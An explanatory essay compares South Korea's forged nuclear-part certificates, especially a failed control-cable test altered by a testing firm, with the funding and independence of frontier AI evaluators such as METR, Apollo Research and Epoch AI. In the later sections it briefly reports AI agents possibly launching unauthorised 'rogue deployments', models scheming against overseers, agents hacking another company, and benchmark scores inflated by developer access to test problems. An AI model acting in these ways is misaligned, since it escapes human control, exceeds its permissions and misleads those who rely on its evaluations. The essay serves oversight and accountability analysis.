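# South Korea's forged nuclear certificates and what they imply for AI auditing

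## Certificates, tests and audits: the terms and the Korean parties

In 2012 and 2013 South Korea discovered that suppliers had delivered parts to its nuclear reactors with forged or altered test documents. Some of those parts were control cables that the reactors would need in an accident. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models raise a similar problem of trust, because a few organisations, some with close ties to the companies that build the models, do much of the outside testing, and everyone else reads the results. How similar the two situations are depends on details such as who hires the tester and who could find out if a result were false. Most of the vocabulary for those details comes from the testing and certification of industrial goods, and can be explained using a cable as an example.

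### One control cable

A control cable is a bundle of metal conductors, each in its own insulation, inside an outer jacket. According to World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors*, the cables in the Korean case carry signals from systems such as reactor cooling to the control room during an accident. The concern is the insulation, a polymer that is often a synthetic rubber. When it fails, the cable either short-circuits or gives the operators a false signal.

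Engineers usually have in mind a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), in which a pipe breaks, water escapes from the reactor's cooling circuit, and the surrounding building fills with hot, pressurised steam. The cable may be forty years old by then. *Consideration of characteristic for nuclear power plant cables* (1993), a Korean engineering paper, lists fire, radiation, chemical fluids, steam and heat as the conditions it must withstand. On the day of delivery, a cable that would fail under these conditions can look identical to one that would survive, and carry current just as well.

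So a laboratory has to put a sample through the forty years and the accident in advance. Jeong, Bhang and Park (2014), in *Method and Experience of Equipment Qualification(EQ) for Cable in NPP*, describe how, writing from the reactor operator's own research institute. The laboratory first ages the sample in an oven. Chemical decay speeds up with temperature in a way that the Arrhenius equation describes, so a short time in strong heat can stand in for decades of service:

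t(service) / t(oven) = exp[ (E/k) × (1/T(service) − 1/T(oven)) ]

Here t is time, T is temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E, the activation energy, measures how strongly the material's decay responds to heat. For example, if E is 1.1 electronvolts, forty years at 50 °C are equivalent to about 13 days at 120 °C. If E is 0.9, they are equivalent to about 46 days. Somebody has to choose the value of E, and most readers of the final report will accept it without checking.

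Next, the laboratory irradiates the cable with a dose that covers both normal service and the accident. It then simulates the LOCA while the cable carries its rated load and voltage. *LOCA Test of Class 1E Cables Using Modified LOCA Profile*, by Lim, Song and colleagues, who built a facility for this, lists temperature, pressure and chemical spray as the conditions to reproduce. Technicians measure the insulation's resistance, which must exceed one megohm for a control cable. Afterwards they unwind the cable, rewind it round a drum forty times the cable's diameter, submerge it in tap water and apply 80 volts of alternating current per thousandth of an inch of insulation for five minutes.

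That last step can change the result. Jeong and colleagues cite work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in which many cables performed satisfactorily in the simulated accident and then failed under water. Even after the test, a cable's appearance is a poor guide to whether its insulation still works. Jackets have cracked and split lengthwise during test programmes. In virtually all of those programmes the insulation underneath kept working, though in several it failed too, apparently because the brittle jacket damaged it as it cracked.

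After these tests, the sample can't be used in a power plant. The plant installs other cable of the same type, so the buyer has to believe both that the sample passed and that the delivered cable matches it. The buyer can learn little about either by inspecting the reel.

### First, second and third parties

The general term for this work is conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, defines it as demonstrating that a thing meets specified requirements. The cable's requirements include the megohm and the five minutes under voltage. They come from industry standards, which in Korea rank below the Nuclear Safety Law and its enforcement rules.

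The terms first-party, second-party and third-party describe who carries out an assessment. If the cable maker tests its own cable, that is first-party assessment. If the reactor operator tests the cable before buying it, that is second-party assessment, because the operator has an interest as a user. Third-party assessment is done by someone independent of the maker who has no interest as a user, such as an outside laboratory.

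An outside consultant who works under the maker's control still counts as a first party; ISO/IEC give the example of a company that hires one to do its internal audits. A consumer protection regulator counts as a second party because it represents the people who use the product. A laboratory that the maker chose and pays is a third party as long as the maker does not control it, since the definition has no condition about payment. Independence in this vocabulary means only freedom from someone else's control or authority, while freedom from bias or conflicts of interest is called impartiality. A laboratory can therefore be independent and still have a strong interest in keeping a particular customer.

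In Korean nuclear practice, a "testing entity" need not be independent. *Application Status of Korean Equipment Qualification Accreditation Program*, by Cho and Shim, includes manufacturers that qualify their own products among the country's equipment qualification testing entities.

### Reports, certificates and audits

An attestation is a signed statement by one party that a product, system or practice meets a stated requirement. Under the ISO/IEC definition, someone reviews the evidence, decides whether it is sufficient, and then issues the statement, which is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. ISO/IEC calls the attestation a declaration when the maker issues it and certification when a third party issues it about a product.

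A test report comes earlier in that sequence. It records what a laboratory did to a sample and what the instruments read. The Korean nuclear industry also distinguishes between quality verification documents and equipment qualification reports. A quality verification document is the test report or certificate that a supplier hands over with a part. Both ordinary and critical parts need one. According to Power Magazine's *Documentation Scandal Strains South Korea's Power Supplies*, reactor components needed quality and safety warranties from one of 12 international organisations that the government recognised. An equipment qualification report gives the evidence that a safety-related part will still work under accident conditions such as heat, steam, radiation or an earthquake. For the control cable, it would contain the ageing calculation, the radiation dose, the record from the LOCA chamber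 and the resistance readings.

Testing, certification and auditing are easily confused. Suppose a cable sample's insulation measures 1.4 megohms, which is enough to meet the standard. Testing means getting that figure by a set procedure, and it doesn't require a pass mark. Certification is a third party's signed statement that the cable meets the standard. Auditing, as ISO/IEC define it, means gathering information about something, such as a process or a management system, and judging objectively how far it meets requirements fixed beforehand. In a laboratory, an auditor would check whether the staff calibrated their meters, kept their records and followed their own procedures, and may never touch the cable. An audit of this kind can therefore find the records in order even if nobody took the measurement they report.

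Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Korea introduced a compulsory scheme for nuclear qualification testers only after the forgeries. According to Cho and Shim, the Korea Foundation of Nuclear Safety reviews an applicant's documents, visits the site, examines staff, facilities, quality assurance and test procedures, and passes the case to a committee. Accreditation lasts three years, with an inspection every year. Inspectors recorded 262 departures from the rules between 2016 and 2019. About 55% concerned quality assurance, mostly a tester not following its own manual, and another 21% concerned test facilities, where calibration faults were common.

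By August 2020 the scheme had accredited 34 organisations, of which 25 could do seismic analysis and two could do LOCA tests. Analysis requires engineers and software, whereas a LOCA test requires a steam chamber, which probably explains much of the gap.

Assurance is a loose term for giving outsiders justified confidence in a claim, whether by testing, auditing or certification.

### The Korean parties

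The companies on the buyer's side of the cable purchase all belonged to one corporate group. KEPCO, the Korea Electric Power Corporation, began as a government corporation and was the country's only electric utility until 2001. Public and foreign investors now hold 49% of it, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Korea*. KHNP, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, received all the nuclear plants when KEPCO split up its generating business, and it operates them and buys their parts. KEPCO owns all of KHNP, according to *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). KEPCO E&C, the engineering company that designs the plants, is another KEPCO subsidiary.

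The supplier and the tester came from outside the group. JS Cable made and supplied the control cable, according to World Nuclear News' *Recabling delays Shin Kori start ups* (2013). Saehan TEP was a domestic testing firm. Baek's *Delay in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Due to Defective Parts* names both companies in its account of the lawsuit that KHNP later brought.

The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC) was the regulator over all of them. The government launched it in October 2011 as an independent body that reported to the president and had a chairman of ministerial rank. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), until then the expert regulator under the education and science ministry, became the commission's technical arm. A separate ministry for trade, industry and energy was in charge of energy policy and the KEPCO companies. The state therefore both regulated the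 buyer and owned a majority of it, though through separate bodies.

In the ordinary course of things a cable's qualification report went through these hands:

| Step | Party | What it had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Commission the test | JS Cable | Its own cable and its own data on the materials |
| Perform the test | Saehan TEP, with part of the work at a Canadian laboratory | The sample and the instrument readings |
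| Review the result | KEPCO E&C | The qualification report |
| Rely on it to install the cable | KHNP | The report, the review, and a delivery that looks fine |
| Rely on it to license and oversee the reactor | NSSC, with advice from KINS | Documents and inspections |

Only the laboratories saw the cable being tested in steam. The Canadian laboratory's findings reached the reviewers through Saehan TEP, and KEPCO E&C and every party after it only read a report.

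By the international definitions, Saehan TEP was a third party, even though the supplier was its client. KEPCO E&C's review was closer to second-party work, since the reviewer and the buyer had the same owner. That need not be a weakness, because a buyer has good reason to want a cable that works, but KHNP presumably also wanted its reactors finished and running, and rejecting a cable would have delayed them. A table of separate companies also doesn't show how well their people knew one another. Physics Today's *South Korean nuclear scandal growing* (2013), summarising The New York Times, suggested that close ties between power companies, suppliers and testing companies had contributed to the forgeries.

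### The same roles in AI

Most of these roles have a counterpart in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a developer as a company that trains a model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. The developer corresponds to JS Cable. An evaluator tests what a model can do or tends to do, and corresponds to the laboratory. An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, using evidence that is not public. KEPCO E&C's reviewers are the nearest Korean equivalent, although Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to be a third party and to look at the whole company, including how it makes decisions about safety. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its behaviour and risks. It often refers to outside evaluators' findings, so it can look like a third-party document, but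 the developer writes and issues it. Any statement in it that the model meets a requirement is therefore a declaration in ISO/IEC's terms. The buyers differ most, because KHNP was a single customer with engineers in a sister company to read the report for it, while most people who use an AI model have nobody to do this for them.

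## How false certificates reached Korean reactors

False documents reached KHNP's reactors in three ways, even though the company could call on KEPCO E&C's engineers. Some suppliers made up certificates without involving a tester. In the cable case, a testing firm changed a bad result it had received. In 2014, the government found that six certifiers it had designated had skipped required tests. A remedy for one of these problems may not prevent the others. For example, rules on who may own a testing firm do not stop a supplier from making up that firm's certificate.

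### Forged certificates for ordinary parts

On 21 September 2012 KHNP received an outside tip about illegal activity among its parts suppliers, according to MIT Technology Review's *How greed and corruption blew up South Korea's nuclear industry* (2019). The company began an internal investigation, and by early November it had told the government that eight suppliers had forged some 60 certificates. The certificates covered 7,682 components of about 230 types, delivered between 2003 and 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates*. The components included fuses, cooling fans and power switches, and reportedly none were critical to safe operation.

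The parts were worth about 820 million won ($782,500) in total, or roughly $100 each. Manufacturers in Europe and the United States had made 95% of them, so many may have been sound even though their paperwork was false. Most of the certificates carried the name of an overseas accreditation body. Nothing in the ministry's account suggests that this body knew about them, so probably no corrupt tester was involved.

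Even a $100 fuse could come with a forged certificate. *Nuclear Procurement System* (Kim, 2015), a master's thesis at Seoul National University that drew on interviews across the industry, attributes much of the forgery to the time that checking parts took. The parts were commercial-grade items, which are ordinary industrial products that need a further check before a nuclear plant can use them in safety-related work. Only one Korean body could do that check, so suppliers either waited for it or went to one of 12 bodies abroad.

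Meanwhile KHNP was shortening delivery times. Kim compared the advertised and contracted deadlines for 660 safety-graded items from May to October 2012 and found that 244 had been given less time, about half of them by more than 30%. Typically the bidding had overrun and the supplier still had to meet the original date. Time pressure is a plausible motive for forgery, but Kim didn't check whether the suppliers with the tightest deadlines were the ones who forged, and the forgeries go back to 2003, well before the period Kim studied.

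KHNP could have caught the false certificates on delivery. But people at the company told Kim that its quality assurance teams were short of staff and checked only whether the required documents had arrived, not whether they were genuine.

More cases followed within weeks. The regulator found nearly 1,000 more parts with fake certificates from two other firms, and state auditors then found two firms that had forged 87 documents between them, according to Deccan Herald's *Fake papers cleared N-plant parts in S Korea*. Those documents guaranteed the raw materials in parts such as pumps and diesel engine cylinder heads.

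Delivery checks were still limited more than a decade later. Asia Economy's *One in Four KHNP Nuclear Plant Bearings Found to Be Counterfeit* reports that inspectors had checked little beyond dimensions and materials, even for bearings that KHNP managed under its highest safety grade. The counterfeits were discovered only when equipment ran at abnormal temperatures.

### The control cable, from bid to reactor

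With the cable, somebody did test the product, and it failed.

In 2004, KHNP decided to buy control cable from a Korean manufacturer, and JS Cable bid, according to the energy scholar Philip Andrews-Speed, quoted by the anti-nuclear organisation WISE (2020). Davis (2014), citing the Korea Herald in *South Korea nuclear power*, adds that JS Cable twice failed to get its cable certified for nuclear use that year, then immediately sold 5.5 billion won's worth of it (about $5 million). KHNP could have refused to buy the cable until it was certified. It is unclear why KHNP didn't, and Davis says only that the sale "somehow" came about.

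Saehan TEP, which was responsible for the qualification test, could not run the simulated loss-of-coolant accident itself, so it sent that part to a laboratory in Canada, which reported that some samples had failed. Ozharovsky (2013), relaying an Associated Press story in *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down*, cites the regulator as saying that the cable failed nine of 12 tests relevant to such an accident. The trade and energy ministry said the cable fell short of international standards for withstanding changes in voltage and pressure, according to Business Standard's *SKorea idles 2 nuke plants after cable tests faked*.

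The Canadian laboratory's result was correct. After reporting the failure to its client, it could have prevented what followed only by also telling someone above the client, and it had no obvious reason to do that once it had made its report.

A Saehan TEP employee then altered the result. The regulator's chairman, Lee Un-chul, told reporters that investigators had found fabrication in the test results and some of the graphs, and that the employee had passed the forged result off as the overseas laboratory's own, World Nuclear News reported. JS Cable could have stopped this, since it made the cable and the tester was working for it. But it would then have had to withdraw or improve the cable, and according to Baek it colluded in the forgery instead.

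KEPCO E&C's reviewers had the best chance of anyone in Korea to catch the change, because they knew what such a report should contain and could have asked the Canadian laboratory for its original. They let the report through, and the press gave two explanations. The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* reported that prosecutors had indicted some of the design company's officials for taking bribes from testing company officials in return for accepting the parts. The same article, reprinted by The Himalayan Voice (2013), adds that KHNP officials were accused of ordering KEPCO E&C to ignore the faked certificates, and that Saehan TEP's top officials and investors included KEPCO E&C staff and their relatives. Both explanations could be true, and under either one the reviewers knew about the change, so more time or better training would not have helped.

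When the cable arrived, KHNP could have ordered a back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the test. This was feasible, since a retest took place after the scandal broke. In October 2013 KHNP reported that the control cable at Shin Kori 3 and 4 had failed both flame and loss-of-coolant tests, according to World Nuclear News. But a company whose inspectors had no time to question documents was unlikely to pay for a second steam test. If the accusation against its officials is right, some people at KHNP would not have wanted one either.

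The regulator also missed the forgeries. The NSSC was still new, but KINS had been doing the technical work for much longer, and Kim's thesis finds that the Nuclear Safety Law allowed inspections of suppliers and certifiers as well as of the operator. In *Korean Industry Perspective on CFSIs*, a KINS presentation on counterfeit, fraudulent and substandard items, Chang (2014) attributed the failure to oversight that concentrated on the operator's own activities and to staff who had little experience of forgery and were unaware of warning signals from abroad. Chang also faulted the regulator for neglecting market practices that harm safety, such as awarding contracts to the lowest bidder.

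Opponents of nuclear power also said that KINS got 60% of its annual budget from KHNP, according to a New York Times report quoted in *South Korea's corrupt and dangerous nuclear industry* (Green, 2019). That is a reason to worry about KINS in general, but it proves nothing about the cable.

Kim (2013), a reporter at The Korea Times, wrote on the day of the announcement that about 5 kilometres of the cable went into each of six reactors, Shin Kori 1 to 4 and Shin Wolsong 1 and 2. The Associated Press reported that the cable had been in use since December 2011. Nobody who handled the report between the steam-chamber test and the cable's installation had raised the alarm before an anonymous tip started the investigation in April 2013. The regulator made its findings public on 28 May.

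Courts have confirmed only some of this. Baek reports the collusion between JS Cable and testing firms including Saehan TEP as fact, in an account of a damages suit that KHNP partly won. A court also sent an adviser at JS Cable to prison. The KEPCO E&C officials had only been indicted for bribery when the newspapers wrote about them, and the order from KHNP was only alleged. In the wider investigation, courts convicted a former KHNP president, Kim Jong-shin. But MIT Technology Review links his case to a bribe he paid a presidential aide for favourable treatment from the government, which doesn't show that he knew about the cable.

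### Certifiers that skipped tests

In June 2014 the energy ministry announced that its auditors had found more false certificates. This time six state-designated certifiers, including the Korea Testing Laboratory and the Korea Testing & Research Institute, were partly at fault. They had skipped required double testing, presumably a repeat of each test, and fabricated results, according to Eco-Business' *Audit finds fake certificates for parts in nuclear plants*.

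Accounts differ on how serious this was. A Korea Times article that Green quotes makes a milder accusation, that the certifiers skipped the double testing and so failed to notice that suppliers had fabricated certificates. It counts 39 fabricated certificates from 24 companies, whereas Eco-Business counts seven from four suppliers. The seven were for parts in nuclear plants. The 39 may include other work by the same six bodies, although the Korea Times article presents the figure as a nuclear matter. The ministry said that the parts covered by the seven certificates directly affected reactor safety, but that KHNP could replace them without shutting anything down.

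These findings come from a ministry, not a court. If they are right, a buyer could have done everything properly and still received a worthless certificate, because the certifier was real, had state approval and had no reported link to the supplier. The ministry was the obvious party to stop this, and by then it had good reason to look. It stopped the practice through a two-month audit, whereas informants had exposed the forgeries of 2012 and 2013.

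### How many documents were false

After the first discoveries, investigators checked test documents for the whole reactor fleet. According to KINS's 2018 account, about 290,000 of these documents came from Korean testers. Of those, 2,234 (roughly 0.8%) were false, and investigators could not verify another 1,583. World Nuclear Association's *Countering Counterfeit, Fraudulent and Suspect Items in the Nuclear Supply Chain* (2019) explains that documents could not be verified when the original supplier had gone out of business or would not cooperate. It combines the two figures into 3,817, but lists 276,000 domestic documents and 290,000 foreign ones. These totals seem to have been swapped, since the percentages printed beside them are correct only if the totals are reversed. About 700 of the foreign documents were false or unverifiable.

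Equipment qualification reports were false more often. Investigators found 62 false ones among 2,699 from Korean testers, or 2.3%, and none among 733 from abroad. A table in Kim's thesis divides the Korean reports by type. It lists 29 false reports among the 2,198 seismic ones, which concern earthquakes. The control cable needed an environmental report, which covers heat, steam and radiation. Of the 501 environmental reports, 33 were false, or about one in 15.

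Chang sorted the 247 false test reports for operating reactors by method. In 105 cases someone had reused an old report. Another 71 fell under "arbitrary issue", which appears to mean that no proper test supported them, and only 66 contained forged test results. So at most about a quarter of the reports resembled what Saehan TEP did, which was to hide a failed test.

Earlier counts differ from the 2018 one, mostly because investigators were still tracing documents:

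| Count of Korean test documents | Examined | False | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early figures, in Kim's thesis | 294,935 | 2,225 | 60,832 |
| KINS in June 2014, from Chang | 289,983 | 2,114 | 3,408 |
| NSSC in 2015, from Cho and Shim | 289,983 | 2,134 | not given |
| KINS in 2018 | about 290,000 | 2,234 | 1,583 |

In October 2013 the government announced different figures: 277 forged documents out of 22,000 for 20 reactors and 2,010 out of 218,000 for eight more, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. Those forgery totals match the early figures in Kim's thesis once the 62 equipment qualification reports are included.

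Between the first count and the last, the number of unverified documents fell by more than 59,000, while the number of false ones barely changed. So most of the documents investigators could not trace at first were probably genuine.

### Reactors, indictments and costs

In November 2012 KHNP took two reactors, Yonggwang 5 and 6, offline to replace the falsely certified parts. After the cable finding of May 2013, the regulator ordered Shin Kori 2 and Shin Wolsong 1 to stop, kept Shin Kori 1 from returning after maintenance, and held back the newly built Shin Wolsong 2. With other units also down, 10 of the country's 23 reactors were offline as summer approached. The three older reactors restarted after KHNP replaced their cable, according to World Nuclear News' *Korean reactors cleared for restart*.

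By October 2013 prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including a former chief executive of KHNP and a vice president of KEPCO. World Nuclear Association puts the extra cost of replacing more than 7,500 parts at about $90 million. Idling the reactors cost far more, an estimated 10 trillion won ($8.4 billion) according to a 2014 parliamentary audit cited by Green. After the cable for Shin Kori 3 and 4 failed its retest, the government also expected those reactors to start about a year later than planned. The Supreme Court later declined to attribute that delay to the cable, because other parts were also defective.

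### Few testers and many forgers

The trade and energy ministry told lawmakers that the nuclear industry had become "an increasingly closed community" (reprinted in The Himalayan Voice). The cable case fits that description because Saehan TEP had financial and family links to the company that reviewed its work, and KEPCO owned both the reviewer and the buyer.

Most of the false documents were ordinary quality verification documents. Kim's thesis counts about 2,500 Korean bodies that could issue these, compared with 42 for equipment qualification reports. The number issuing ordinary documents had risen sharply after private firms entered the business in the early 2000s. Certifiers told Kim that they had come to depend on suppliers for business, which gave the suppliers power over them. A supplier who wanted a favorable result had many certifiers to choose from, though the eight suppliers in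 the 2012 case apparently produced their false documents without using one.

False reports were, however, about three times as common in equipment qualification, where there were fewer testers. They were most common in environmental work, which includes the steam tests that few Korean laboratories could run. This comparison is weak evidence. Investigators could check qualification reports against the raw test data, so they may have caught a larger share of the forgeries there, and with only 62 false reports in total, a few corrupt firms could account for the whole difference.

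For commercial-grade items, Korea had a single domestic certifier. Kim argues in the thesis that the long wait for it encouraged suppliers to forge certificates, but doesn't accuse the certifier itself of corruption. Kim therefore recommends tightening the entry standard for ordinary certifiers so that there are fewer of them, and setting up more certifiers for commercial-grade items.

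## Who tests frontier AI models and who pays for it

Frontier AI models, the most capable at any given time, have far fewer outside testers than Korea's reactor parts had, and nobody keeps an official list of these testers. The closest substitute is the system cards developers publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders.

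The researchers mapped 519 evaluations, of which 68% were internal. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, a little over two per card. The same outside evaluators appear across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds this work. Some funders would recur by chance in a small field, but the researchers found significantly more concentration than chance alone would produce. This result doesn't explain the concentration, and the reason may simply be that few funders care about the subject.

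The map can only include what people chose to publish. Developers write the system cards, so they can leave out a test that went badly. Evaluators also keep some information secret. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, sorts information about its funding and its relationships with developers into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers refer to unreleased models by codename, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Counting evaluations also gives a quick test the same weight as a month of work.

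### The main evaluators

Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of private evaluators. They name the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as examples of government evaluators.

Taxpayers fund the two government institutes, so neither needs a developer's fee, but both need developers to give them access to models. A 2023 American executive order required AI companies to give the government safety-test results before releasing new models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). The institutes can publish findings in their own names, but developers also report some of those findings in system cards.

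*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic of such regimes, quotes AISI as saying that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. The essay objects that evaluators let development continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, which leaves the burden of proof on the public. Korea put that burden on the supplier. This rule is safer if the qualification report is genuine, but it also gave JS Cable a reason to want a false one.

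METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donations pay for nearly all of its work, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Its listed donors include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and AISI. METR has taken no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It seems to have tightened its rule on employees, because *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* once described METR as open to their donations if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

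The developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with METR on pilot risk assessments and given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which companies meter model use.

Control over publication is more complicated, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes it in unusual detail. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

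Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval. This time no company could veto the report, but each could redact its non-public information and could withdraw silently until it approved the use of that information. METR decided which redactions were important enough to mention. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR acknowledges that its reliance on strong working relationships with developers affected its decisions. This admission makes METR easier to trust, but readers still can't tell what the report would have contained without those concessions.

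METR has since examined individual companies in more depth. It tested OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents and assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. It started with philanthropic funding, including a grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It had raised seed money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y, and philanthropy would continue to pay for part of its governance work and research.

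The new company evaluates developers' models and is also building tools to monitor AI agents. It planned to offer those tools first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, so an evaluation client may also be a potential customer for them. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved a board seat for a director independent of both the company and its funders. The board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could outvote that one. The framework that Apollo Research released in September 2026 calls for assessments to be reported publicly, but this is a proposal for the field, and the terms of Apollo's existing contracts may differ.

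Apollo Research planned to open an office in Washington in June 2026 because of increased interest from the US government, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Irregular, also a commercial firm, specialises in security, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

### Fees, credits, access and stakes

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer for something else.

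The most familiar problem is the client-pays arrangement, in which the party under assessment chooses and pays its assessor, as JS Cable did with Saehan TEP. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many assessors are small, so one company's repeat contracts could become a large part of their income. The paper proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would then select and pay the assessors. Contributing 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI would cost developers roughly $10 million to $50 million each.

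Without a fund of this kind, professional rules could at least limit conflicts of interest. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that financial auditors may not audit a company they have a financial stake in, and that AI assurance has no equivalent rule. The article covers the wider market, including firms that test AI for insurers and carmakers. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs one such firm, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator was "nearly impossible" because the field was still so undeveloped.

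Donated computing credits are a less visible form of payment. METR takes no fees but uses a significant number of free tokens. Barnes listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives, and said several developers provided it for research even when no evaluation was under way. A developer that withdrew this access would therefore disrupt METR's research as well as the evaluation of its own model. Grants can pay for computing instead. In July 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, $600,000 for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*.

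Auditors can get access to an unreleased model only from its developer. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement in which METR said that developers had given it non-public access, but that it did not yet have formal arrangements and access commitments. The 2026 risk report relied on agreements, but these still let a company leave without explanation.

Evaluators now want more access than they have had. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations have not included developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether their safeguards work. Apollo goes further, arguing that evaluators need the same access as employees. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and says that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

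The argument is convincing, but an evaluator who works inside a company for months has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. Developers also have a reason to refuse deep access, since it could expose trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes using secure hardware to let evaluators examine a model's internal computations without seeing its raw parameters. That would protect the developer's secrets, but the developer would still have to agree to it.

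Financial stakes are harder to trace. A funder who owns shares in a developer may lose money if an evaluator reports something alarming, even if the developer never pays the evaluator. METR and Epoch's published donor lists don't include what the donors own. Evaluators can hold stakes as well. Epoch invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio, and says that any gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. These holdings probably give Epoch little incentive to flatter any one company, but they do give it some interest in the industry doing well. Koivula and Tlaie add that staff who come from AI companies may still hold shares they can't yet sell.

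Refusing developers' money also makes an evaluator more dependent on its donors. Epoch lists about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, roughly 96% of the donations for which it gives an amount. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also helped to start Apollo. Epoch and METR both list Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors. They have also both worked for the European AI Office, and they worked together on a software benchmark in 2025. None of these links is improper, but they make the ICML paper's result easy to believe.

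Such funding can also stop suddenly. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a blog post that draws on Redwood's tax filings. The drop may overstate the loss of funding, because nonprofits often record all of a multi-year grant in the year they receive it. Redwood continued to operate, but its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years.

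### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch created to test AI models. Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models could not see the answers during training.

OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math benchmark. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several potential funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned these problems and had access to the questions and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the score. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, and permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

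Epoch asked for permission to disclose this before it announced the benchmark in November 2024. It received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The first four versions of Epoch's paper did not acknowledge OpenAI. The fifth, released on the day of the o3 announcement, thanked the company for its support, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong by one of Epoch's contractors. Epoch still didn't say that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions.

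Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement either. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and avoid discussing the problems by email, which must have made the benchmark seem more private than it was. Epoch later said its agreement with OpenAI had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, but that it had not done so systematically.

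In January 2025, after the contractor's post, Epoch's associate director Tamay Besiroglu apologised and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose. Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Readers replied that a verbal promise was weak and that even a written one would be hard to check. OpenAI could also have benefited without breaking the promise, by using the problems to compare versions of a model and keeping the changes that raised the score.

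The holdout set was meant to be an independent check. A much lower score on problems whose solutions the developer had never seen would suggest that the developer had made use of the others. But Epoch was still finalising the set in January, and its lead mathematician wrote that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% score. The mathematician thought the score was genuine, and OpenAI staff denied that the data had guided o3's development. Nobody has shown that the score was false. The critic Gary Marcus nevertheless called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", in a comment that Meyer quotes.

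A developer who knows the questions can raise a model's score without making the model better at mathematics. Cable testing has no close equivalent to this problem, because knowing the temperature and pressure of the steam test in advance does not make a bad cable pass. The Canadian laboratory's original report would have exposed the Korean forgery, but a complete and accurate record of the FrontierMath test might still have misled people.

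Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It has largely followed through. Its funding page lists its work for developers, including a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI in 2026 and model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, also from Epoch, discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The same page reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Confidentiality probably made those errors harder to find, because few outsiders could read the problems.

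Epoch changed what it discloses, but OpenAI kept its exclusive access, and Epoch still works for companies whose models it tests. Disclosure lets readers discount a score, but it doesn't show how large the discount should be.

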